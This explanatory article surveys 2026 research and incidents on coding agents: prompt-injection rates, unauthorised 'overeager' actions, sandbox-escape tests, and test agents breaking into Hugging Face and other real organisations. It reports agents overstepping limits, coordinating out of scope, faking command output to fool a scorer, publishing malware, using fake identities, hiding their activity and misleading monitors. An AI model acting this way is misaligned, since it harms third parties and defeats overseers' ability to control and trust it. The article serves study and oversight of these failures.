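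The shortfall probably occurs because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost always fail in others, where further attempts achieve little. An attacker who learns from each failure tends to reduce the shortfall, because later attempts are better than the first.

For a company with many developers, the average number of successful attacks is easier to calculate because the attempts don't have to be independent. If 10,000 agents each read one hostile README and the success rate is 0.21%, the attack will succeed on 21 of them on average. But if the agents all use the same model and settings, they will tend to fail together, so a given README might fool none of them or hundreds.

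### Agents that do more than the user asked

Wang and colleagues also investigated why agents caused harm when nobody was attacking them. They examined 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of these, the agent had already read output that revealed the hazard, but it never mentioned the hazard before acting. Most of these cases look like mistakes, although a model can notice a hazard without writing it down.

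To test this explanation, the researchers took the replications where each model went wrong most often and added a note after each tool output. When the note named both the hazard and its consequence (for example, that the tests drop the production database), Sonnet caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions. The other models improved less, causing harm in up to 62% of sessions. The models caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions with an irrelevant note of the same length, and in 67% to 80% with a restatement of the user's rule.

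This is strong evidence that the agents hadn't recognised the danger. The warning is less useful as a defence, because someone must know about the hazard to write it. A developer who knows that the tests drop the production database should give the tests another database instead.

Some sessions look more like overreach. The researchers replayed the decisive moment of 208 harmful sessions by the five models. In 42 of them, the model kept choosing the harmful step. No single change the researchers tried made much difference in those 42, including a warning placed immediately before the step. DeepSeek and Gemini accounted for 37 of the 42.

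In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran about 7,500 trials on 500 artificial tasks to study a related problem, agents taking actions the user hasn't authorised. They call such an action overeager whether or not the agent knows it is unauthorised, so their figures include honest mistakes as well as overreach. In one task, the user casually asked the agent to tidy a folder containing some rubbish, some project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of the production passwords. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted everything in the folder.

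In paired tests, Claude Code was never overeager when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it was overeager in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed only that statement. A benchmark that states the limits clearly may therefore make agents look safer than they are with real users, who seldom list what is off limits.

Restating a rule barely helped in ROGUE-AI, but that is consistent with this result if written rules work when the agent can recognise that its next action would break them. An agent told to leave certain files alone can obey, but one told not to change production data may still run the tests if it hasn't recognised that they change that data.

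Qu and colleagues also found large differences between products. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were overeager in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, an open-source agent that tends to stop and ask before continuing, was overeager in 0.2% to 4.5%. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products. The researchers ran the products without their permission checks, so the higher figures don't apply to Claude Code with its classifier on. They also kept only tasks that could separate a cautious agent from a reckless one, so these rates are unsuitable as estimates for ordinary work.

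The same caution applies to *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up that searches for tasks likely to provoke this behaviour. It found overeager actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks across four products and five models.

### Whether agents can escape, and whether they do so unasked

Two kinds of test produce headlines about AI escaping its sandbox. Researchers either ask an agent to break out, to measure whether it can, or give it an ordinary task and leave a way out, to see whether it tries to escape without being asked.

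SandboxEscapeBench measures models' ability to escape a container. According to Rashidi, the benchmark places known weaknesses in the container, such as misconfigurations and kernel flaws, and capable frontier models can find and exploit them. Wang and colleagues mention a similar exercise by Perplexity, an AI search company, which told agents built on twelve models to attack its sandbox. Several got past its network restrictions.

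Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also escaped its test sandbox after researchers told it to try. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) says it reached the internet "without authorisation", which is confusing because the same article says the model was instructed to attempt the escape. The test showed that the sandbox was weak and the model skilful, but it is poor evidence that the model would have tried to escape on its own.

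Ability still matters for security even if a model never misbehaves unasked, because in a prompt injection the attacker does the asking.

Anthropic's Siren test, published in November 2026, measures how inclined agents are to leave a sandbox without permission. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes 26 sandboxes, each with an easily found weakness. The agent gets a routine maintenance task and can find something useful outside the sandbox, such as a password. Some tasks can't be finished without leaving, but no instruction permits the agent to leave. Across more than 1,700 scenarios, the newest Claude models looked outside, or tried to, 21% to 32% of the time. They misused what they found in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for the older Mythos 5.

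Stating the rules helped here too. When the system prompt described the sandbox and its limits, the newest models went outside it in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, according to Anthropic's announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). Clubic reports that Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter of them.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports different numbers for a similar test. Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, and Mythos 5 did so in 39%. Anthropic may have changed the scenarios or counted a broader range of actions. Either way, a percentage from such a test means little without a definition of failure.

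OpenAI tested how its models respond when something blocks them. After a reviewer model refused a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying something similar, while GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error in the working environment, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, but the behaviour resembles Cursor's agent switching off a sandbox that had blocked its command.

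In a third test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and left an easier target in the test's own infrastructure. Sol made a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

Both companies ran these tests without the safeguards in their released products, and both acknowledge that their models may recognise a test. In Siren, the newest Claude models raised the possibility that they were being tested in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% to 36% for the two older ones. Clubic reports that Anthropic's researchers don't know whether the newer models held back because of their training or because they suspected a test.

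## Break-ins during AI companies' own tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents they were testing had attacked real organisations over the internet. Most of the headlines about AI escaping come from these incidents. The agents were all taking cybersecurity tests, in which a model typically has to break into a computer system and retrieve secret data called a flag. The testers had removed safeguards that would normally stop a model from hacking, to measure its full capability.

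Testers also keep transcripts of each agent's actions and reasoning, so investigators have much better evidence than they had for the SaaStr deletion, where the agent's explanation came only afterwards.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Cyber Daily, the company said the attack matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been forecasting. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the attack came from its own models.

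#### Impossible tasks and a flawed package service

The models were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw and tells it to capture the flag using only that flaw. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw doesn't let anyone reach the flag. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

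The agents had no direct internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, an internal service that could reach the internet and fetched packages for them. Previously unknown flaws in Artifactory let agents reach the internet through it. Agents also found that they could leave messages for one another there, although OpenAI meant them to work separately.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't download, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. By the end of that month, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*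 (2026) highlighted this decision.

The agents' traffic then crashed Artifactory on July 4. OpenAI blocked the flaw it had found, switched to a clean copy and resumed testing on July 7. A day later, agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach the internet again. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the messages.

On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed online, and shared them. By July 13, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions. The agents reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to the software it shipped.

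#### METR's investigation

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26, 2026, draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

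The agents organised themselves. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed work on to other agents. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the group.

Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't submit the flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a model would check their transcripts for cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this check worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI wasn't running the check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

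According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

METR's investigation had important limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without a note. The investigators had only six days on site, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR's count of messages is therefore more reliable than its account of the agents' reasoning.

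#### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI and METR disagree somewhat about the motive. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports OpenAI's first statement that the models were looking for a solution to the test. OpenAI's technical report in August also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR found that many agents were already sure their task had no solution and were more focused on fooling the scorer. METR's account seems more likely because it explains why agents that already had the flags kept going. It is also more worrying because it would mean the agents attacked another company to avoid getting caught cheating.

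The two reports also conflict over whether agents tampered with records of their own actions. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which agents had disguised a command or faked its output, though OpenAI may have been referring to different logs. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests, and according to both reports, the deception was aimed mainly at the automated scorer, not people.

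OpenAI treats the agents as one collective and writes that it "successfully completed its objectives". METR says the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period it studied. The break-in succeeded, but it doesn't seem to have helped the agents with the test.

OpenAI's first statement also gave the company a fairly generous share of the credit for detecting the incident. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity and that Hugging Face had detected and stopped it. The technical report dates OpenAI's decisive alert to July 19, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out, and that alert came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face published its own 23-page report in July, but OpenAI contributed to it (Fortune, 2026), so METR's is the only one of the three accounts by an outsider.

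### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

All six runs used test environments from an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed. The prompt also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag.

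Claude Opus 4.7 carried out four of the runs. It couldn't find the flag on its assigned target, but it came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In its reasoning, it described the website and its users as real, yet it assumed the company was part of the exercise. It copied login details and user data, and in one run also deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, because it expected the fictional company to install it. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One company's system leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would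 be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

In the third incident, an internal research model's target shut down partway through the test. The model ran experiments to find out whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a sealed copy, and broke into unrelated systems nearby. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

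#### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the test set-up, calling these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In September, it concluded that the models' conduct had been misaligned. It cited recklessness and biased reasoning, in which Claude interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

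The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged that 79% of it did. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly described incoming evidence as real only about 1% of the time. Some of that gap arises because the copies had to answer a direct question, but Mythos 5 did address the issue, describing the evidence as simulated 72% of the time.

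Anthropic also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to the attack, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the attack about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package there.

Anthropic's optimism about the research model also looks premature. In its July report, Anthropic took some comfort that this model, the newest of the three, had stopped without being prompted. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases.

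In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the test, but the quit command didn't work because of a misconfiguration. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. It also broke into another organisation's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious as these four.

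### AISI's test with open internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also attempted prompt injection itself, by planting instructions where it expected other AI coding tools to read and follow them. AISI has found no resulting harm.

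AISI says this was not a sandbox escape. The agents had permission to use the internet and didn't try to break into AISI's own systems. AISI hadn't told them not to deceive people or use the internet to attack anyone, because it hadn't thought that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. This doesn't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

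Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* draws the same distinction between its own tests, where internet access was an error, and AISI's, where it was deliberate. Anthropic found that in its four incidents, Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done. These reassurances don't extend to AISI's test, where an agent left public offers to collaborate and later agents reused accounts it had left behind.

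Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. In October, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

### Misconfiguration and overreach in the same event

| Agents | Barrier that failed | What the testers had told them | Evidence that the targets were real | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
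| OpenAI's agents | Isolation from the internet, through flaws in Artifactory | To use only the specified flaw | They were using real customers' login credentials | Hundreds joined the attack |
| Opus 4.7 | Internet block that nobody had put in place | That they had no internet access | A working website with real users | Continued, assuming the company was part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 at Anthropic | The same missing block | The same | Many signs, some of which it noticed | Decided it was in a simulation and continued |
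| Anthropic's research model | The same missing block | The same | Genuine security certificates, then a real company's name | Continued until it recognised the name |
| Early Opus 4.6 | The same missing block | The same | It briefly considered that the machines might be unrelated | Continued, and tried several times to quit |
| Mythos 5 at AISI | None, since AISI allowed internet access | To solve the challenge, with no ban on deceiving people | A human maintainer who objected | Edited its earlier activity and considered a new identity |

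Anthropic's agents were able to reach other organisations because their test environments were misconfigured. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But the misconfiguration doesn't explain why Mythos 5 spent hours looking for a phone number and money so that it could publish malware. A person taking the same test would probably have realised that something was wrong. Correcting either the network settings or the model's conduct could have prevented the harm.

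Whether that conduct was overreach depends on what the agent knew. The case for calling it overreach is strongest with OpenAI's agents, because they had a clear rule about which flaw to use and recognised that the attack was out of scope. OpenAI also made mistakes by giving agents impossible tasks, letting many of them share one Artifactory login until early July, and restarting the tests without understanding the message board.

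Following an assignment that another agent posted on the message board is a form of prompt injection, because the other agent has no authority to assign work. METR notes that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which may explain why they went along with such requests. Their actions can still count as overreach, because they knew the attack was outside their task.

Opus 4.7's behavior is closer to a careless mistake, because the model seems to have taken permission into account without checking whether it had any. In Anthropic's replays, more evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice prohibiting access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%. A firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

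Mythos 5 falls somewhere in between, and "reckless" is a safer description than "knowing". It acknowledged early on that the attack would be wrong if the internet was real, then explained away the evidence that it was. Anthropic also checked the model's internal activity for unstated doubt that it was in a simulation, and found only weak signs.

### How far the tests resemble coding agents on sale

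The test agents differed from commercial products in several ways. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.7 were products, but they were tested without their usual safeguards. The testers had also told the agents to hack something, which few developers ask of a coding agent. Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and OpenAI gave some agents much larger reasoning budgets than its products allow. Agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board.

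Both companies later checked whether their product safeguards would have helped. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that Codex's harness and system prompt could cut the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems in ExploitGym to less than 1% of its previous level. Codex's reviewer agent would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs that OpenAI checked. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the experiments after the incidents, and users have to turn on the reviewer agent.

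Anthropic's filters against hacking would have stopped its three main incidents almost immediately, because the instructions described an attack. This is little evidence that the filters would stop a break-in during an ordinary coding session, where the instructions would look harmless. Claude Code's auto mode is a more relevant comparison for such sessions.

| Incident | Share of actions auto mode would have blocked |
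|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% |
| Internal research model | 7% |

Anthropic expects that auto mode would have stopped the first two attacks but not reliably the third, because the research model's attack looked unusually similar to an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode has instructions to allow. A different monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's statements about a simulation misled it. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

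OpenAI and Anthropic intended to keep their test agents off the internet, but commercial coding agents can run without that restriction. With its sandbox off, which is the default, Claude Code on a developer's laptop can reach the internet and can often use real credentials. An agent with this access could affect other people without first finding a flaw in a package service.

The behaviour also occurs outside hacking tests. The agent that left the first note in Artifactory was only looking for a file. In another training task, OpenAI asked an agent to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time directly. OpenAI's training rewarded successes like this, which may have taught the model to look for similar workarounds.

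Anthropic also built simulated software tasks that an agent couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Like other rates from tests built around a trap, these are far higher than the rates in everyday use, but developers do sometimes give agents tasks that they can't complete as asked. The agents that published 13,000 internal screenshots had been given such tasks while working for real companies.

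## The dispute over calling these incidents rogue AI

Many headlines about the break-ins called the agents rogue. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* covered the AISI test in which an agent invented identities and tried to get malicious code into a public project. Security specialists have objected to the word, but the two sides often mean different things by it. "Rogue" can mean that an agent knowingly broke a limit, which is close to overreach. It can also mean that an agent pursued goals of its own, or that it ran where nobody knew about it or could stop it. There is good evidence that some agents knowingly broke limits, but very little that any were rogue in the other two senses.

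### The case that the headlines overstate

In October 2026 the trade publication CSO Online interviewed about half a dozen security professionals, who blamed the AI companies for skipping basic precautions. *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), a post on a blog written in the voice of an AI, summarises the interviews. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said the agents that reached Hugging Face weren't "super smart" and had used a security gap caused by poor configuration. Dan Wallach of the research organisation RAND complained that the break-in lasted for days and "nobody noticed". The interviewees said AI companies ignore people who have built sandboxes for decades because they treat containment as a branch of AI safety, a field in which they consider themselves the experts.

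These complaints are broadly fair but need some correction. The agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, so better settings might not have been enough. OpenAI's on-call staff also saw an earlier alert and let the test continue, which is arguably worse than having no alert.

Wallach cites Mistral as a company that did better. When it launched its Large 4 model in October, Mistral mentioned that the model had tried to operate outside its test environment and that staff had cut it off. That supports Wallach's point about monitoring, but it is also another case of a model trying to leave its test environment.

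Other specialists made similar arguments over the summer. Aviv Nahum, who runs Above Security, told Axios that the incidents were "preventable security mistakes" and not an "autonomous rebellion" (*Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, 2026). A week later, people who build agents for cyber-defence said in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) that agents going beyond their test environments was nothing new. That is a reasonable criticism of companies that were caught unprepared, but it gives little reason for calm, because if agents regularly leave test environments, developers should expect similar behaviour from the agents they buy. Kristin Lowery of the security company Optiv draws roughly that conclusion in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026), calling the behaviour "a repeatable risk pattern". Alspach adds that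 the tests took place under conditions very different from those in most businesses.

Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, blames the design of the agents. A language model produces plausible text, and a plausible plan for passing a hacking test might include stealing the answers, which a junior engineer would know not to do. If a harness carries out such plans for days without supervision, something will eventually go wrong. Newport compares this to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. If the dog gets out and damages the neighbours' cars, the owner has been foolish, and it would be silly to say the dog had gone rogue.

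This explains an occasional strange action better than it explains the Hugging Face attack, which hundreds of agents joined. Newport also expects any agent built this way to act erratically, but training seems to matter much more than he allows. In OpenAI's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the test's own infrastructure, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, Higgins (2026) objects to the word “rogue” because it implies that an agent independently decided to do something prohibited. Higgins finds no sign of this in the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September, which included access to Australian and US government databases. The agents were doing fairly mundane data collection and resorted to hacking when websites didn't provide the data. Higgins argues that OpenAI could have told them not to hack, and apparently hadn't.

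The evidence for "apparently hadn't" is weak. Higgins relies on a message in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was reviewing its agents' use of the internet. The message doesn't show what instructions the agents had. Higgins also writes that AI cannot act independently. If that were true, no agent could be rogue, and there would be little point in examining the incidents.

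### Agents that knew the limit

OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, according to The Indian Express. The reporter Sam Schechner, quoted by Newport, described it as one of the first real examples of a "loss-of-control scenario". Krueger (2026) had already used stronger language in *Rogue AI is already here* in March, before any of these break-ins had come to light.

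The best evidence on this side is METR's finding that the Hugging Face agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. That seems to meet Higgins's definition of "rogue", and METR published it a month before Higgins wrote that nothing known about OpenAI's September incidents suggested rogue behaviour. It also contradicts Hermes's claim that the models were doing what the exercise implied in every documented incident. METR's investigation had limits, but only a large error would reverse this finding.

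Coding agents also break rules in ordinary work. TechTrenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies* describes how its author's coding agent pushed code to a shared repository without asking. The author then wrote a rule against this, in capitals, in a file the agent reads at the start of every session, and the agent did it again. It may have knowingly disregarded the rule, or the rule may have had little influence among everything else in its context. The author takes the blame for giving the agent permission to push along with "a sentence telling it not to". Most developers would probably call the tool annoying, but the agent did cross an explicit limit, which no one has established for some of the incidents in the headlines.

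Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI escaping human control, have become somewhat more alarmed. The Indian Express reports that they now think agents have become better at exploiting weak environments, and that companies have applied basic controls less well than the two had expected. They still don't think humans are losing control, because people could intervene, the agents were trying to complete assigned tasks, and there is little evidence that the agents have persistent goals of their own.

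Their point about tasks applies only loosely to the Hugging Face agents. Trying to get away with cheating is still connected to the task, but it is very different from what OpenAI asked for.

### Different classes of failure

The security researcher David Sancho takes a middle position in *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* (Infosecurity Magazine, August 2026). Sancho calls the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents "different classes of failure". OpenAI's model found and used an unknown flaw, and seems to have recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle. Anthropic's models reached real systems because of a misconfiguration, used conventional techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and believed they were in an isolated exercise. Sancho still recommends limiting what an agent can reach and what permissions it has in both cases.

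Separating the cases is sensible, but Sancho wrote before Anthropic re-examined its own. The company has since concluded that Mythos 5 explained away evidence that its targets were real, so "believed" is too generous for that model, though it still fits Opus 4.7 fairly well. The distinction therefore separates some of Anthropic's incidents from each other, as well as separating the companies.

Sancho also stresses that neither company's models developed malicious intent. That is probably true, but it doesn't make the models' conduct acceptable. A locksmith hired to test one front door who also opens the neighbour's may mean no harm, but the neighbour would still have good reason to complain. Anthropic called its models' conduct misaligned because it was reckless, without claiming that the models wanted to hurt anyone.

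Some alarmed headline writers make the opposite mistake of treating a failed barrier as evidence that an agent wanted to be free. Opus 4.7 had no barrier to get past, and the early version of Opus 4.6 kept trying to end its test, which is hard to reconcile with a desire to escape. Even OpenAI's agents, which got past a real barrier, were mainly focused on the test.

A company's carelessness doesn't show that its agent behaved well. The practitioners in CSO Online are right that better isolation would have prevented most of the harm, and isolation is usually easier to fix than a model. But a developer who has to give a coding agent internet access and real credentials can't rely on isolation as much, so they need to know how the agent behaves with that access.

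### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR's catalogue of incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions had 44 entries by June 2026. METR grades each incident on two scales instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. The overreach scale measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Examples in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) include breaking out of a sandbox, getting around a safeguard and acquiring resources the agent wasn't meant to have. The deception scale measures what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to the user, erasing evidence or choosing a method because it was less likely to be detected.

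Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. The tiers are a useful measure of severity because a company can use them to see which precautions would have been enough. METR then has a model, Claude Opus 4.7, rank the incidents within each tier by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing, or to discover the deception. Seven of the incidents involved Opus 4.7, so it was partly ranking its own conduct, though only within tiers.

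Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if somebody had applied it. That finding may be out of date, because METR compiled this version before the summer's disclosures, and in October OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

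The monitors also have weaknesses that the catalogued agents didn't exploit. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, the closest equivalent to a model's written reasoning. METR therefore thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same.

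The catalogue can't show how common such behaviour is. METR took 18 of the incidents from its own tests, where it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept only the most interesting. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from anonymous companies. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes, and a company that disclosed nothing wouldn't appear. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the incidents more realistic. But it warns that it can't rule out much worse ones that companies didn't report or didn't notice.

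METR collected the incidents for a study of "rogue deployments", which are probably closer to what many readers imagine when they see "rogue AI". Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it robust against a serious effort to shut it down. It expected the risk to grow within months. METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

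The four companies gave METR unusual access, but on terms that favoured them. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice, and all could redact non-public information. METR also admits that it held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to preserve its working relationships.

The Hugging Face attack doesn't quite meet METR's definition of a rogue deployment. OpenAI knew that the agents were running, because it had started them, but it didn't understand what they were doing together. By July the agents were closer to a rogue deployment than anything METR had described in the spring.

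*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, also grades the summer's incidents, placing them at Level 2 on a five-level scale of loss of control that starts at 0. Using a scale is better than arguing about one word. But the institute also lists "scheming" among the behaviours it sees, which is a claim about an agent's motives. Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge University quoted by The Indian Express, objects that using words such as "scheming" and "deceptive" can mean assuming an intention that the behaviour doesn't establish. This objection applies less to METR's scales because they depend largely on what it would take to catch the agent, though "knowingly" still requires a judgement about what the agent understood.

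### A television season that an agent may not have deleted

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that the edited episodes were gone and postponed the premiere from November 22 until 2027. The raw footage survived, but the backup of the edited episodes had failed.

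TV4's explanation changed during the day, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. The broadcaster first blamed a technical fault and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said this was not a case of an AI agent acting independently. At about 3 p.m., TV4 announced that its investigation had traced the loss to "the human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI". Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* reports that TV4's own news desk had meanwhile repeated Aftonbladet's claim.

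The headlines were much more confident than this record allows. One at TechRadar read "Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season", but the article beneath it, *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*, asks whether an AI agent was definitely responsible. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* gives TV4's finding in its second paragraph but does not reflect it in the headline. Infostart's *Az AI gondolt egyet, és törölt egy még be nem mutatott sorozatot* (2026), published on October 16 after TV4's denial, says in its headline that the AI deleted the series on a whim and gives the denial in its last paragraph. The word "reportedly" at least warns readers that the claim is uncertain, but there was no evidence that an AI had acted on a whim.

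TV4's denial doesn't completely settle the matter. "The human factor" could cover an employee who gave an AI tool too much access or told it to delete the wrong folder, and Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that Lindqvist did not rule out AI involvement. TV4 hasn't published its investigation, and Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. But the only people who have spoken under their own names deny that an agent did it, and Wang and colleagues were right to mark the claim as contradicted by its source. Even if an AI tool did delete the files, nothing suggests it exceeded its instructions.

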